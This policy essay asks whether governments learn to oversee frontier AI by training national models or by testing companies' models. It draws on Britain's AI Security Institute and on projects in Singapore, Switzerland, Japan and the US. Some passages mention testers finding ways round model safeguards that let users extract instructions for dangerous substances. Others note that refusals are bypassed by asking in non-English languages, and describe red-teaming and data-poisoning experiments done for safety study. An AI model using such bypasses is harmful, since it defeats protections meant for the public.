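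The strongest form of Collins and Evans's idea is that someone who learns a field by talking with its practitioners, without doing the work, could in principle become indistinguishable from them in any test of language alone. They call this a "bold conjecture" and accept that it may be wrong. In 2007 they began a series of experiments with blind people to find where the idea fails, and were surprised not to find a limit. They also expect such a person's understanding to fade or become distorted without regular contact with practitioners.

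If they are even roughly right, most officials don't need to train models themselves, but they do need to keep spending a lot of time with people who do. Nearly all of the people who train frontier models work for the companies, and officials who learned everything from them would be exposed to the influence that Clark feared. A public training team would give officials somebody independent to talk to. This may be the best argument for having one, and it requires much less than the original premises did. A few practitioners whom the regulator could easily consult would be enough, and they might work at a university.

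### From builders to regulators

A training team helps oversight only if what it learns reaches the people who make the decisions. At the US Food and Drug Administration's centre for vaccines, blood products and gene therapies, the same people, called "researcher-reviewers", do laboratory research and review companies' products (Kusinitz, Braunstein and Wilson, 2017, *Advancing Public Health Using Regulatory Science to Enhance Development and Regulation*). In 2013 a new influenza virus, H7N9, appeared in China, and the usual way of making the materials for testing vaccine potency gave poor results. The centre's scientists solved the problem with a technique they had developed earlier in their own laboratories.

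This is a good precedent for regulators who do hands-on science, but the scientists were making materials for tests and did not have to produce a commercial vaccine to do so. The AI equivalent would be closer to building evaluations than to training a national model. The account also comes from the centre's own staff, and Kusinitz and colleagues do not compare the researcher-reviewers' decisions with those of reviewers who do no laboratory work.

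The same agency organises its expertise on medical devices differently. *Advancing Regulatory Science With Computational Modeling for Medical Devices* describes a separate research office with 130 full-time scientists and engineers, who do their own research on computer modelling and advise the review teams, including on the models that companies submit. A public AI laboratory could serve a regulator in this way. But Cohen and Levinthal warn against relying on a few "gatekeepers" to bring outside knowledge into an organisation, because their colleagues must know enough to understand them, and because in a fast-changing field nobody can be sure who will need which information. They mention Japanese firms that moved research staff into marketing and manufacturing, often for several years. A government could similarly move staff between its training team and its regulator. If it never does,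 and the two groups rarely meet, the regulator will gain very little.

A government could learn about training faster by hiring people from AI companies than by training its own model. Someone who has helped train a frontier model knows things that a public team could not discover by training a smaller one. *Foundations for the Future* (2021) distinguishes between building an in-house team and consulting outside experts, individually or in panels. A panel might be enough for a rare task, such as reading the logs of a failed training run, provided its members did not depend on the company involved.

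Governments face several obstacles in hiring from AI companies. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) names fixed government pay scales and slow hiring, and Lu and colleagues say that the best engineers now earn as much as professional athletes. Some recruits would also hope to return to their old employers, which might make them lenient reviewers of those companies. Cohen and Levinthal doubt that a firm can gain absorptive capacity just by hiring, since newcomers take a long time to learn how the organisation works. That problem is smaller for a regulator, because it mainly wants these recruits for their knowledge of the companies they have left.

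Engineers who stop training models will soon have an outdated knowledge of how it is done. Regular testing of new models and access to the companies' staff would slow this down, and a training programme would slow it further. A government that could hire only ten engineers with training experience would probably get more from them by having them review the companies' records than by having them build a smaller model. But some of them might not join, or might not stay, unless they could train models of their own.

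## Why did Britain choose to test models instead of building one?

Britain's government did roughly what Clark advised. In April 2023 it announced the Foundation Model Taskforce, which was meant to give the country "sovereign" capability in foundation models. By September the taskforce was hiring researchers to test companies' models, and by November it had become the AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute. The government explained at the time why it wanted to test models. In 2024, after a House of Lords committee had pressed it, the government first explained why it did not want to build one, citing the cost and the immaturity of the market. Officials seem to have barely discussed whether they would learn more by building a model.

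### BritGPT and Sentinel

In February 2023 Tony Blair, a former Labour prime minister, and William Hague, a former Conservative leader, published a report on science and technology that argued for a British capability in large language models. According to the House of Lords' *Large language models and generative AI* (2024), they said this could support future public services, reduce reliance on outside suppliers and help the government react quickly as the technology advanced. That spring Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, proposed a state-backed model called BritGPT as part of an industrial strategy for AI.

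Blair and Hague (2023) came much closer to the argument about oversight in a second report that June, *A New National Purpose*. They wrote that a government cannot effectively regulate what it does not understand and cannot predict, and they thought Britain's government was in this position. Its advisory bodies had overlooked the transformer, the design behind today's language models, until ChatGPT was in the headlines. Most people who understood the newest systems worked for companies, and the country's senior professors were often some way behind them.

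Blair and Hague proposed a national laboratory with the placeholder name Sentinel. Its staff would work out how to examine advanced models, keep Britain's understanding close to the frontier, and support kinds of AI that companies were neglecting, especially ones whose workings people could interpret. Sentinel would be the "brain" of a future British regulator and eventually of an international one. Blair and Hague reasoned that nobody yet knew how to judge whether an advanced model was safe, so a regulator would have to do research to regulate at all.

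Sentinel's researchers might well have trained models, since part of their job was to design more controllable ones. But Blair and Hague wanted them to understand the frontier, not to advance it unless safety improved too. The plan was mostly to test the most capable systems with unusually deep access. Sentinel would rely on companies to hand over their code and other details, at first by choice and perhaps later by law.

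The laboratory would have been expensive. Blair and Hague compared it with DeepMind, which had spent about £1 billion a year before merging with another part of Google, and they thought it better to fund no laboratory than one too small to matter. They also wanted far more computing power than the government planned. The supercomputer due in 2026 would have let the whole British state train about one model on the scale of GPT-4, four years after OpenAI did. A separate plan would have given researchers 3,000 AI chips, a tenth of the number OpenAI had used for one model. Blair and Hague asked for 30,000.

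### From sovereign capability to testing

The taskforce was two months old by then. The UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce to help UK build and adopt*, a press release of 24 April 2023, said the money would go into infrastructure for foundation models and into buying AI for public services, with the first pilots due within six months. The taskforce was supposed to build "sovereign" national capabilities, spread safe and reliable models through the economy and make Britain globally competitive. The government did not define "sovereign" or promise that the state would train a model. Safety was part of the plan from the start, though. Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, called it the greatest capability Britain could develop and said the taskforce would put it first.

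By 7 September the mission was almost entirely about safety, and no longer included the pilots in public services or the aim of global competitiveness. The body renamed itself the Frontier AI Taskforce that day. In its first progress report, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) wrote that the prime minister had asked it to build a research team that could evaluate risk at the frontier of AI. It warned that models that became better at writing software or modelling biology might also help attackers. It wanted somebody neutral to develop the tests, because otherwise the AI companies would be "marking their own homework".

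This is a good reason for a government to test models, but the Frontier AI Taskforce gave no reason against training one. Britain probably chose testing for practical reasons. It was hosting the first AI Safety Summit in only eight weeks, and a new team could have some tests to show by then but not a large model. Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI had already promised deep access to their models, so the team had models to test. It had very few people who could have trained a large model, and Britain's new public AI supercomputers were not yet running at full capacity.

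Viscount Camrose, then the minister for AI, gave a similar account to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee on 28 November (*Large language models*, 2023). Baroness Stowell, who chaired the committee, asked him to admit that the government had moved to "safety first" since publishing a policy paper in March that stressed innovation, and he did. He said that much of what ministers said had necessarily been about safety because so much effort had gone into the taskforce, the new institute and the summit. He did not mention any decision to test models instead of building one.

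The institute was about a month old when Camrose spoke, and he listed three purposes for it: to evaluate frontier systems, to do and support basic safety research, and to exchange information at home and abroad. The institute was much like a smaller Sentinel, but it had no AI regulator to advise because Britain left regulation to the bodies that already supervised each sector, such as health or finance. It also could not compel companies to do anything.

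### Staff, money and access

When Ian Hogarth became the taskforce's chair in June 2023, its parent department had about 1,500 civil servants and one frontier AI researcher, who had three years' experience and had paused a PhD to join. Eleven weeks later, according to the Frontier AI Taskforce, the team had more than 50 years of combined experience. In his second progress report, *Frontier AI Taskforce*, Hogarth (2023) put the figure at 150 years by the end of October. Donelan (2024) told the Lords committee the following April that the institute had 30 technical experts with 168 years of frontier experience between them, an average of between five and six years each. She called this the largest technical team of its kind in the world.

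The government built this team remarkably fast. But the staff's years of experience reflect whom the institute hired, and are very little evidence of what they learned by testing. Early recruits came from DeepMind, Microsoft, universities and safety organisations. Some of them may have helped to train large models before they joined. If so, the institute gained part of the knowledge that a national model was supposed to provide by hiring people who already had it. The team did not avoid training altogether either, since the taskforce arranged computing power for fine-tuning, a form of post-training, in its first months. The British case is therefore weaker evidence than it seems of how well testers would do if none of them had ever been involved in training a model.

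Camrose put the institute's budget at about £65 million a year for the rest of the decade, or £400 million in all. Most of it would go to staff, and the rest to computing power and a highly secure workplace. The yearly figure is about a fifteenth of the DeepMind budget that Blair and Hague had used as a benchmark. They may have been right that a lab building frontier models needs that much money, but a team of testers proved useful with far less.

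The same money would not have paid for much training. Epoch AI told the Lords inquiry that renting the computing power to train a model might cost $40 million to $100 million, and building and maintaining the infrastructure $300 million to $600 million. The institute's annual budget was worth roughly $80 million at the time. Spending all of it could have paid for one rented run in that range, with nothing left for the staff needed to plan it. The resulting model would soon have been out of date, whereas the institute's staff could examine each new model as it came out.

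In November 2024 the science minister, Lord Vallance, told the Lords that the institute had privileged access to leading models from companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, both before and after release. His speech is in *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)* (2024) in Hansard, the official record of Parliament. That week the institute had published a detailed report on its tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. A year later it had tested more than 30 frontier models, according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence Legislation* (2025).

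The most telling case came in June 2026. In Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a minister, Baroness Lloyd, says the institute was one of only a handful of organisations that could test Mythos and Fable, two very powerful Anthropic models, before their release. One peer said its staff had found ways around both models' safeguards, including weaknesses that might let a user extract instructions for making dangerous substances. Lloyd did not dispute this. She thought companies grant early access because they respect the institute. They also have an interest in staying on good terms with the British government, but finding such flaws before the models' release clearly took skill.

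So a government can learn important things about frontier models without having built one. Nobody knows whether Britain would have learned more by building one, because no British team trained a large model and then examined the same systems. People with that experience might have found other flaws, or found the same ones sooner.

### The Lords ask for a sovereign model

Stowell also asked Camrose in November 2023 whether the government might develop its own large language model. Camrose saw advantages "in principle" but wanted to wait for evidence on how capable the next models would be, which sectors they could help, and whether suppliers already offered the same thing on good terms. Meanwhile, the public supercomputers would keep the option open. These are sensible questions for a government that wants to use AI, but they don't address what its officials would learn from training a model.

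The committee's report, published in February 2024, compared three ways to get a model for government use. Buying one off the shelf would be quick and cheap, but the government would have too little control over its safeguards and data handling, and would depend on the supplier. Developing one from scratch would give much more control but would be expensive and risky, and the committee thought such work "ill-suited to Government". It preferred that the government commission an outside developer to train a model to the government's standards and license the government to run it on its own secure machines. It formally recommended only that ministers explore the options and whether any was feasible.

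The House of Lords report touches on oversight in one sentence, which says the government might use an in-house model to try out new safety or regulatory features. That would be useful because officials could see how a rule affects a real model before imposing it on companies. They would learn much less about training, because under the committee's preferred option the developer would supply the software and expertise for it. The committee advised against training from scratch because it thought government was bad at this kind of research and development, but someone who believes in learning by building would see that weakness as a reason to start.

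Donelan sent the government's answer in April 2024. The government considered it "not suitable", and perhaps not even feasible, to develop a sovereign model at that stage, because the market for language models was immature and changing very quickly. It also said the infrastructure would cost a lot to sustain. In the meantime, it was working to improve openly available models for its own use. The government gave this answer in the section on adoption, among plans to spread AI through public services, and covered the institute and its 30 experts in a different section, so it evidently regarded a national model and expertise about frontier AI as separate matters.

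Lionel Tarassenko, a machine learning researcher at Oxford who had recently joined the Lords, objected more bluntly on 31 October 2024. In a general debate on science and the economy, he said that a sovereign model would be "pointless" (quoted in The Stack, *House of Lords homegrown "sovereign" British LLM plan slammed as "pointless"*). He argued that Britain could not afford to compete with the big American companies in training models as large as GPT-4 or Gemini. He wanted the government to back British companies working with medium-sized models and give them privileged access to public data.

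Three weeks later, when the Lords debated the committee's report itself, Tarassenko proposed that Britain instead pretrain a set of medium-sized models on linked and anonymised NHS records, including scans, laboratory results and discharge summaries. One of these "HealthGPTs" might suggest a diagnosis and the right dose of a drug to a family doctor. Academics and companies would pay to use the models, and he expected the income to cover the costs within five years. He therefore accepted public money for pretraining but objected to racing the American companies. A model built to teach officials would not have to compete with them.

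He later changed his mind about a general model too. In November 2025 he asked the government whether it was time to start on one, now that Britain had enough computing power. He had a point. Vallance had told the Lords that Isambard-AI, the public supercomputer in Bristol, would have more than 5,500 Nvidia chips, and it began work in the summer of 2025. At DeepSeek's speed per chip, the whole of Isambard-AI could pretrain a model like V3 in about three weeks:

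2.66 million chip-hours ÷ 5,500 chips ≈ 484 hours ≈ 20 days

The calculation leaves out the experiments that come before such a run and assumes that every other user of the machine would wait.

By June 2026 Tarassenko was a senior adviser to the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for AI, which he declared as a conflict of interest. He told the Lords that a British model would cost "millions of pounds, not billions of dollars" if the Turing led the training. Blair and Hague had wanted to take AI away from the institute in 2023 because they thought it had failed to keep Britain at the cutting edge. Tarassenko argued for a British model because the United States might cut off access to its models, Britain should not rely on Chinese ones, and a British model could respect copyright and be open about how it was made. People at the Turing would learn from such a project. Tarassenko did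 not suggest that they might then help the AI Security Institute, although that would be an obvious use of their experience.

### A fund for companies

Lloyd promised to look into the Turing proposal, but the government had already chosen another route to sovereignty when it set up the Sovereign AI Unit in 2025. In Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence: UK Preparedness*, a minister said the unit was meant to strengthen Britain's own AI capability and make sure that British firms can compete and lead globally. Its fund has £500 million to invest directly in British AI firms. A separate £1.1 billion plan for AI hardware includes up to £400 million to buy new types of chip.

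Baroness Berger asked on 1 June 2026 whether the fund might pay for a British model, given that countries such as Switzerland and South Korea were investing in their own. Lloyd replied by listing the fund's five priorities: efficient computing, new AI laboratories and models, health, scientific discovery, and "trust, integrity and assurance" (Hansard, 2026). The last is the closest to oversight, but the fund invests in early-stage companies, so it will presumably support firms that sell ways of checking AI systems. That could give the institute better tools, though it would not in itself teach officials how a frontier model is made.

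The fund has invested in two companies that develop models, Ineffable Intelligence and Cosine, and Cosine plans a model called Lumen Sovereign. This may well be good industrial policy, but most of the expertise will probably stay with a company, as in South Korea. Ministers have told Parliament that they want the unit to help create competitive companies, reduce dependence on foreign suppliers and give Britain a stake in the industry. They have not listed understanding frontier AI among its aims. When peers ask about the risks of frontier models, ministers talk about the AI Security Institute.

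The Tony Blair Institute has moved closer to the government's position. Its *AI isolationism "would be a mistake"* (2026) presents a paper for governments worldwide. The paper argues that building everything at home, from chips to frontier models, is too slow and expensive, and beyond most countries' reach. It recommends that governments control a few critical systems themselves and accept depending on outsiders for frontier models, on negotiated terms. The argument is about economic and political power, and a country that accepted it would still have to decide how its officials should learn to judge the models it depends on.

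### Access by permission

The AI Security Institute has access to new models because their developers allow it. In 2024 the Lords committee warned that relying on voluntary commitments from a few firms would be naive, and asked for mandatory safety tests of the riskiest models. In November 2024 Vallance promised binding requirements for the few companies developing the most advanced models, and a legal basis for the institute. In June 2026 peers were still asking when the promised bill would come.

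Anthropic had recently released Fable even though the institute had found ways around its safeguards, and one peer wanted the institute to have the power to delay or stop such a launch. Lloyd answered that the existing regulators best understood the risks in their own sectors, and that the government had advised companies and regulators on how to protect themselves. The institute's staff had enough expertise to find the weakness in time, but they could not make anyone act on it. Training their own models would not have given them that power.

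Access also depends on the US government. According to one peer, President Trump gave Anthropic less than 90 minutes that month to block anyone who was not an American citizen from using Mythos and Fable, and by 16 June nobody could use them anywhere. The institute had already done its tests, but next time the order might come first. A British model would then usefully give researchers something to study and keep them in practice, but they could not use it to find out what the unavailable American model could do.

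British officials have not yet had to make the judgements that training experience would help with most. No British law requires a company to justify its training plan, show that it filtered its data properly or explain a failed run. The institute mainly has to find out what a model can do and whether its safeguards hold, and testing answers those questions best. If the promised bill ever requires companies to submit their training plans, somebody at the institute will have to decide whether the plans are good enough. The researchers who came from industry in 2023 would be the natural people to ask, but by then they will have been away from the companies' training runs for years.

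## What did Singapore, Switzerland and Japan learn by building?

Singapore, Switzerland and Japan each paid a public team to train large language models, which Britain decided against doing. The teams have written at some length about the experience. If governments learn to oversee frontier AI by building models, these teams' lessons should be relevant to oversight, and some of the people or findings should have reached a regulator or an AI safety institute.

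Nearly everything known about the projects comes from the people who ran them. The best source on motives is Lu and colleagues, some of whom worked on the Singaporean and Swiss models. They are candid about difficulties, but they have an interest in showing that the work was worthwhile. They answer a list of questions about their experience, none of which is about judging other developers' models.

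### Singapore: from scratch to borrowed models

Singapore is the clearest test, because its builders say the main motive was to gain in-house expertise. The second was concern about sending sensitive material to outside companies' systems. The government decided to build in late 2022, around when ChatGPT appeared, and gave the job to AI Singapore, a national research programme. AI Singapore named its models SEA-LION, short for Southeast Asian Languages in One Network.

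In 2023 the SEA-LION team trained two small models from scratch, with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, mainly to go through the whole process once. Another reason to start from scratch was that the licence of Meta's first Llama model ruled out commercial use, and the team wanted businesses to be able to use SEA-LION.

That December the government announced a two-year programme worth 70 million Singapore dollars, or a little over $50 million. According to the official announcement, *Singapore pioneers S$70m flagship AI initiative* (2023), the programme aimed to train AI specialists, help industry, and build trust in AI through a deeper understanding of how language models work and more research on governing them. The third aim is close to the argument for learning by building. The government planned to extend SEA-LION to between 30 and 50 billion parameters.

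The team never trained a model of that size from scratch. By the time it began version 2, other developers had released good open models licensed for commercial use, though their training data included little Khmer, Burmese or Lao. Frontier developers were also training on so much text that a government team, limited to data it could legally use, could not keep up. So the team switched to continued pretraining of these open models, starting with one of 8 billion parameters and moving to one of 70 billion in version 3.

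*SEA-LION* (Ng, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team chose training data for two smaller models in version 3. The team ran trials on 10 billion tokens each, varying the proportions of English, computer code and Southeast Asian languages, and settled on 55% Southeast Asian text, 25% English and 20% code. It included English partly because models tend to lose some of their old abilities when they train on new text. The model built on Llama still got worse at following instructions, and the team had to restore the skill with more post-training and by merging the model with others from the Llama family.

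For version 4, the team reduced the model to 27 billion parameters. Users in the region had said smaller models suited them better because they were cheaper to run, and the team decided it did not need to compete with the frontier while other people's open models kept improving. *OpenSeal* (2026), a paper on a rival method, reports that the version 4 model built on Google's Gemma received about 500 billion tokens of further pretraining, up from 200 billion for version 3, even though the model was smaller. It also notes that the team had not yet published a technical report on version 4, so outsiders could learn little about how it was made.

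The models have since grown again. *SEA-LION-v4.8* (2026) presents models with 30 billion and 120 billion parameters, both adapted from NVIDIA's Nemotron family. They use only 3 billion and 12 billion parameters for each token, which reduces the computing needed to run them. The team also built a post-training system in which the model attempts tasks in up to about 3,000 simulated settings at once. A much larger NVIDIA model scores each token of its answers, so that the smaller model learns what the stronger one would have written instead.

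The SEA-LION team therefore did one round of training from scratch, on models of at most 7 billion parameters, and spent about three years adapting other people's models. Lu and colleagues now advise governments with limited money or expertise to concentrate on post-training an open model. This is sensible for a country that wants a useful model. But the team stopped training from scratch because it wanted a better model than it could make that way, not because it had nothing more to learn. A programme that aimed only to build expertise could have kept training small models.

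Borrowing a model also has technical drawbacks. The team kept NVIDIA's tokenizer, the component that cuts text into tokens, because changing it would have meant changing trained parts of the model. For Khmer, Lao and Tamil, this tokenizer produces about five times as many tokens as an earlier SEA-LION tokenizer did. As a result, the model can process much less text at once in those languages and benefits less from extra training data in them. The team also included no Filipino in this round of pretraining.

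### Switzerland: training at full size

Lu and colleagues say the Swiss project began because researchers wanted to know whether Alps, the country's new public supercomputer, could handle training on the scale of the frontier. Alps has about 11,000 NVIDIA chips of a type suited to AI. The team, led from the universities EPFL and ETH Zurich, also wanted Switzerland to have control over AI and the ability to build it, and to show that developers can respect data owners without making a much worse model.

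The result, Apertus, came out in September 2025 in two sizes, 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues call the larger one the first fully open model trained at this scale (*Apertus*, 2025). The team published the weights, the training code, the scripts that rebuild the training data, and copies of the model saved at intermediate points, so outsiders can check what went in and see how the model changed during training. About 40% of the pretraining text is in languages other than English, and the data covers 1,811 languages.

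The Swiss team's strictest rule was to honor website owners' objections even for text collected before they objected. Owners can publish a file listing pages that automated programs should not collect. Developers who respect these files usually check them only when they collect the text, so they keep old copies from owners who have since objected. The Swiss team checked the January 2025 files for about two million of the largest sites and removed all text, going back to 2013, from sites whose files blocked AI crawlers. This removed about 8% of its English text and 4% of the rest. If a site's file was unavailable, the team kept the text.

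Choosing and filtering the data was one of the hardest parts, although all of it was already public. Even agreeing on the policy took a long time. The pretraining run went better than the team expected. The worst problem came when the team tried a less precise number format to save time. Training ran about 26% faster, but after some 300 billion tokens the prediction error rose sharply, so the team went back to an earlier copy of the model and the old format.

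Near the end of pretraining, developers usually gradually shrink the adjustments to a model's parameters, which noticeably improves it. The 8-billion-parameter Apertus improved this way, but the 70-billion-parameter version hardly did, a problem nobody could have found by studying only the smaller model. The team's best guess is that the larger model's adjustments had been too small throughout training. A tight schedule had left no time to work out the right setting for a model of that size or to try several.

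The team also built experiments into the training run. It planted passages from old books in the training data, repeating some once and others up to 128 times, to measure how much repetition it takes before a model can reproduce a text. It used a training method that leaves some tokens out of the prediction error, so the model is never trained to predict a whole passage. The model did not reproduce even the passages repeated 128 times word for word. The team planted other examples for research on data poisoning, in which an attacker slips text into the training data to change a model's behaviour. These experiments require control over pretraining, so a tester who receives a finished model cannot repeat them.

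### Japan: a centre for studying models

Japan's programme began with researchers who did not want to leave the field to a few large companies. The National Institute of Informatics (NII), a public research institute, set up a group called LLM-jp in May 2023. *LLM-jp* (2024) gives the group's goal as developing strong, open Japanese models. The group had more than 1,500 members from universities and companies in 2024 and more than 2,700 by April 2026.

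The education ministry gave this work a different purpose. On 1 April 2024 NII opened a research centre to carry out a ministry project on the transparency and reliability of generative AI (NII, 2024). The centre describes its task as making models transparent by working out how they learn. Sadao Kurohashi, who directs both the institute and the centre, repeated this aim in a progress report to a ministry committee (Kurohashi, 2026). He writes that besides producing a high-performing model, the project should publish its data and training recipes so that researchers can analyse how language models work, and should train people to do AI research. Of the three projects, this one has the official purpose closest to understanding AI.

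The centre had 149 people in July 2026, including 43 researchers and 60 research assistants. One of its early models had 13 billion parameters, and its largest, from the third generation, had 172 billion. For the fourth generation, LLM-jp-4, the centre trained models with 8 billion and 32 billion parameters from scratch on about 11.7 trillion tokens, according to Kurohashi's summary of the project. The larger one scored 7.82 on a Japanese conversation test, compared with 7.29 for OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was by then about two years old. LLM-jp's current list adds versions with 33 billion parameters, and the centre plans to release larger ones before the end of March 2027.

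The findings about how models work are more scattered. According to Kurohashi's summary of the transparency research, between July 2025 and March 2026 the centre made a test of factual accuracy called BuzzerQA, trained a model to check each step of a mathematical argument, and studied how models store what they have learned. It also found that carefully chosen examples could match a much larger set in post-training. This research is useful, but people could do much of it on somebody else's open-weight model, and the centre used Llama and Gemma to write some of its training examples.

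Building matters more when a question depends on the training data. If a model states something false, researchers need to search its training data to tell whether the falsehood came from there or the model generated it. They can't do this with most open-weight models, but LLM-jp publishes its data. NII says it discloses even its failures, which companies seldom do. Anyone can use the published material, so people who didn't do the training benefit too.

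### Which lessons would help an overseer?

Several of the lessons that builders stress most are of little use to someone who oversees a frontier company. For example, Lu and colleagues say that teams underestimate how much they need good software systems for running a large training job, and that such systems can double efficiency. Regulators don't run training jobs, so this knowledge would at most help them judge whether a company's reported chip-hours were plausible, and published figures already allow a rough check.

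The difficulty of getting data in Southeast Asian languages is another lesson mainly useful to other builders, since a frontier company with billions of dollars has different problems. In May 2024 Singapore's minister for communications and information, Josephine Teo (2024), told Parliament that researchers had so far used open government records and data that partners contributed for free. Data owners later wanted more money. For some subjects, such as farming in rural areas or the lives of migrant workers, the team found nothing suitable online and had to send people to do interviews. The team's lessons about tokenizers are also mainly useful to other builders.

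The Swiss work on data rights is much more valuable. If a company tells a regulator that it cannot remove text whose owners objected after the company collected it, the regulator can now point to a team that did so for 11 years of web data, and can say roughly how much the team lost. The team designed its filters to meet the data rules in the EU's AI Act and had lawyers among its advisers so, unlike most regulators, it has first-hand experience of turning a legal duty into code.

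An official who studied its filter for toxic text would learn to ask companies better questions. The team trained classifiers for nine languages and removed the worst-scoring 5% of documents in each. It exempted mathematics, code and some educational collections, and had no such filter for the other 1,800 or so languages. A company could truthfully say "We filtered toxic content" about a filter with similar gaps. The official would know to ask which languages the filter covered, where the cut-off was and what the company exempted.

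Singapore's experience bears on rules about modified models, such as the European Commission's guideline that a modification brings a provider's duties if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. The 120-billion-parameter SEA-LION received only 33.5 billion tokens of further pretraining, and then post-training. Its safety score, which measures how well it tells harmful requests and answers from harmless ones, rose from zero to 65.6 in Tamil but fell from 55.2 to 49.3 in Indonesian. So a fairly small amount of training can make a model safer in one language and less safe in another. People who adapt models routinely discover this, but a regulator that tracked only compute would miss it.

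Experience with unexplained events like those in the Apertus run would help a regulator judge companies' incident reports. At one point the 70-billion-parameter model's prediction error stopped being a valid number. The team went back to an earlier saved copy of the model, ran the same stretch of training again and had no further trouble. It believes a hardware failure was the cause but isn't certain. It is no more certain about what caused the weak response at the end of training. A regulator who had never trained a model might find a company's "we think it was the hardware" evasive, or might accept it every time. Someone who had been through such a run would know that it is often an honest answer, and would ask whether the company had rerun that part of the training.

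Testing models in local languages is the lesson other governments can adopt most easily, but it is also the one that least requires them to train a model. The Singaporean team writes its test suite with native speakers, and the suite now covers seven Southeast Asian languages, including Filipino and Burmese but still not Lao or Khmer. Mark Pereira of AI Singapore told GovInsider (Thian, *What Singapore's SEA-LION teaches us about the makings of local-language AI*) that such tests matter for safety because developers mostly train their models to refuse harmful requests in English, so people get round the safeguards by asking in another language. His team has built a separate model, SEA-Guard, to catch such requests. An overseer needs to know about this weakness in frontier models, but linguists and testers could find it without pretraining a model.

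Most of these lessons are now published. An official in Brussels or London can read how the Swiss filtered their data, which weakens the case for every government to train its own model. There is still a case for somebody to train one publicly, since companies would be unlikely to publish as much. Reading also would not give the official the tacit knowledge that comes from training a model.

That part stays with the people who learned it, so retention matters. Lu and colleagues do not say how many engineers the projects have lost, but published contributor lists give a rough idea for Singapore. The SEA-LION paper from April 2025 lists 31 authors, and 21 of them appear again among the contributors to version 4.8 in September 2026. Keeping two-thirds of a team for nearly a year and a half is respectable in a field where companies pay so much. Some of the other ten may have moved to different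 work at the same institution.

### Did any of it reach a regulator?

There is no sign that what the Apertus team learned reached Swiss regulators or an AI safety institute. The contributors and advisers listed in the Apertus report come from ten institutions: universities, research institutes, the supercomputing centre and a law firm. None is a regulator or an AI safety institute. Neither the report nor Lu and colleagues mention anyone who went on to work for one, or an official who asked the team for advice. Antoine Bosselut, one of the three leaders of Apertus, helped write the guide for governments, but it covers how to obtain a model, not how to oversee the companies that make them.

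Singapore has much closer links between builders and officials. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which launched the national programme with AI Singapore and a public research agency, both regulates and promotes the digital economy. IMDA's *National Multimodal LLM Programme*, a page last updated in January 2026, repeats the aim of understanding language models and researching their governance. It describes the models and the companies trying them out, but gives no results for that aim.

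IMDA and AI Singapore did work together on one test. In late 2024 IMDA brought 54 experts from nine countries to Singapore to look for cultural bias in four models, including SEA-LION, Anthropic's Claude and Meta's Llama. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025) names AI Singapore as the local partner. The organisers hid the models' names from the experts, who in half a day drew out 1,335 biased answers, 86% of which took only one prompt each. The exercise was a success, but AI Singapore could have helped to find these experts, who came from fields such as linguistics, sociology and cultural studies, even if it had never trained a model.

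*Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026), one of the few outside assessments, praises Singapore for combining local models with safety tests across languages. It describes the two as parallel efforts and does not say that either improved the other. The country's AI safety institute is a separate body, the Digital Trust Centre, which the government chose for the role in 2024. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that the institute led, involving safety institutes and government offices from several countries. The participants tested two open-weight models in ten languages and found that safeguards were usually a little weaker outside English. SEA-LION's builders were an obvious group to consult, since the languages included Malay and one of the models was a Gemma model. Yet no contributor to the test appears on either SEA-LION author list.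 The builders may have given informal advice, which author lists would not show.

The best evidence of a finding being used beyond the group that produced it comes from Japan. The same joint test used 48 prompts about private and sensitive information from AnswerCarefully, a collection developed by NII's centre. Japan's AI Safety Institute took part and marked the answers in Japanese. People from the two bodies had already met through this kind of work, as both sent participants to the bias test in Singapore in a Japanese group of six (University of Tokyo, 2024). Japan had founded its safety institute in February 2024, according to *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (2024). NII's centre opened two months later, so the government had two new bodies with overlapping interests from the start.

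This is a real but small contribution, since the 48 prompts made up about 7% of the test's 699. Britain's institute writes this sort of testing tool without a national model. But a team that has to make its own model behave well has a strong reason to collect such prompts, so the training project may well explain why Japan had them ready. No public record from any of the three countries shows a builder helping an official judge a frontier company's training data, its account of a failed run or its plan for the next model.

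## What do the US national laboratories train, and does it help oversight?

The United States would not need a new institution to train a large model, because its Department of Energy already has 17 national laboratories. Together they design nuclear weapons, do research in physics, energy and biology, and run some of the world's largest supercomputers. Americans who want the government to build AI usually think of these laboratories first.

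The computers are the most obvious reason. According to *AERIS* (2025), a paper on an Earth-system model that Argonne National Laboratory trained, Argonne's Aurora machine has 10,624 nodes with six Intel AI chips each. Each chip can do up to 4.58 × 10^14 operations a second in a number format common in training. If the whole machine ran at 23% of its peak, as DeepSeek's chips did for V3, its speed would be:

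10,624 × 6 × 4.58 × 10^14 × 0.23 ≈ 6.7 × 10^18 FLOP per second

At that speed, Aurora would pass the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP in about 17 days. Keeping 64,000 chips that busy would be very hard, and other scientists want to use the machine too. But the government has the hardware for a large training run.

The laboratories also employ people with security clearances and have handled dangerous technology for decades. This matters for oversight because if a model gives instructions for making a weapon, somebody has to check whether they would work, and the people who can do that often need a clearance.

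### AuroraGPT

Argonne's main language model project is called AuroraGPT. insideHPC's *Argonne Releases Aurora Exascale Supercomputer to Researchers* (2025) quotes Rick Stevens, who leads the project, as saying it aims to build a foundation model for science that combines knowledge from fields such as biology and chemistry. Argonne paid for the project from its internal research budget.

The early plans were grand. TechRadar's *The GPT to rule them all* reported that Argonne had begun training a model with a trillion parameters, and was testing the process on 64 of Aurora's nodes. The laboratory later described a series of models with between 8 billion and 400 billion parameters or more. The one pretrained model that Argonne National Laboratory's *AuroraGPT* describes as complete is much smaller. It is called AuroraGPT-7B-2T, after its 7 billion parameters and 2 trillion training tokens:

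6 × 7 billion × 2 trillion ≈ 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP

That is about a seventy-fifth of the compute the Swiss team used for the larger Apertus, and Aurora could in theory finish the training in under four hours. So the laboratory had enough chips, but it had to adapt software written mostly for NVIDIA's chips to work well on Intel's, and learn how to run the training.

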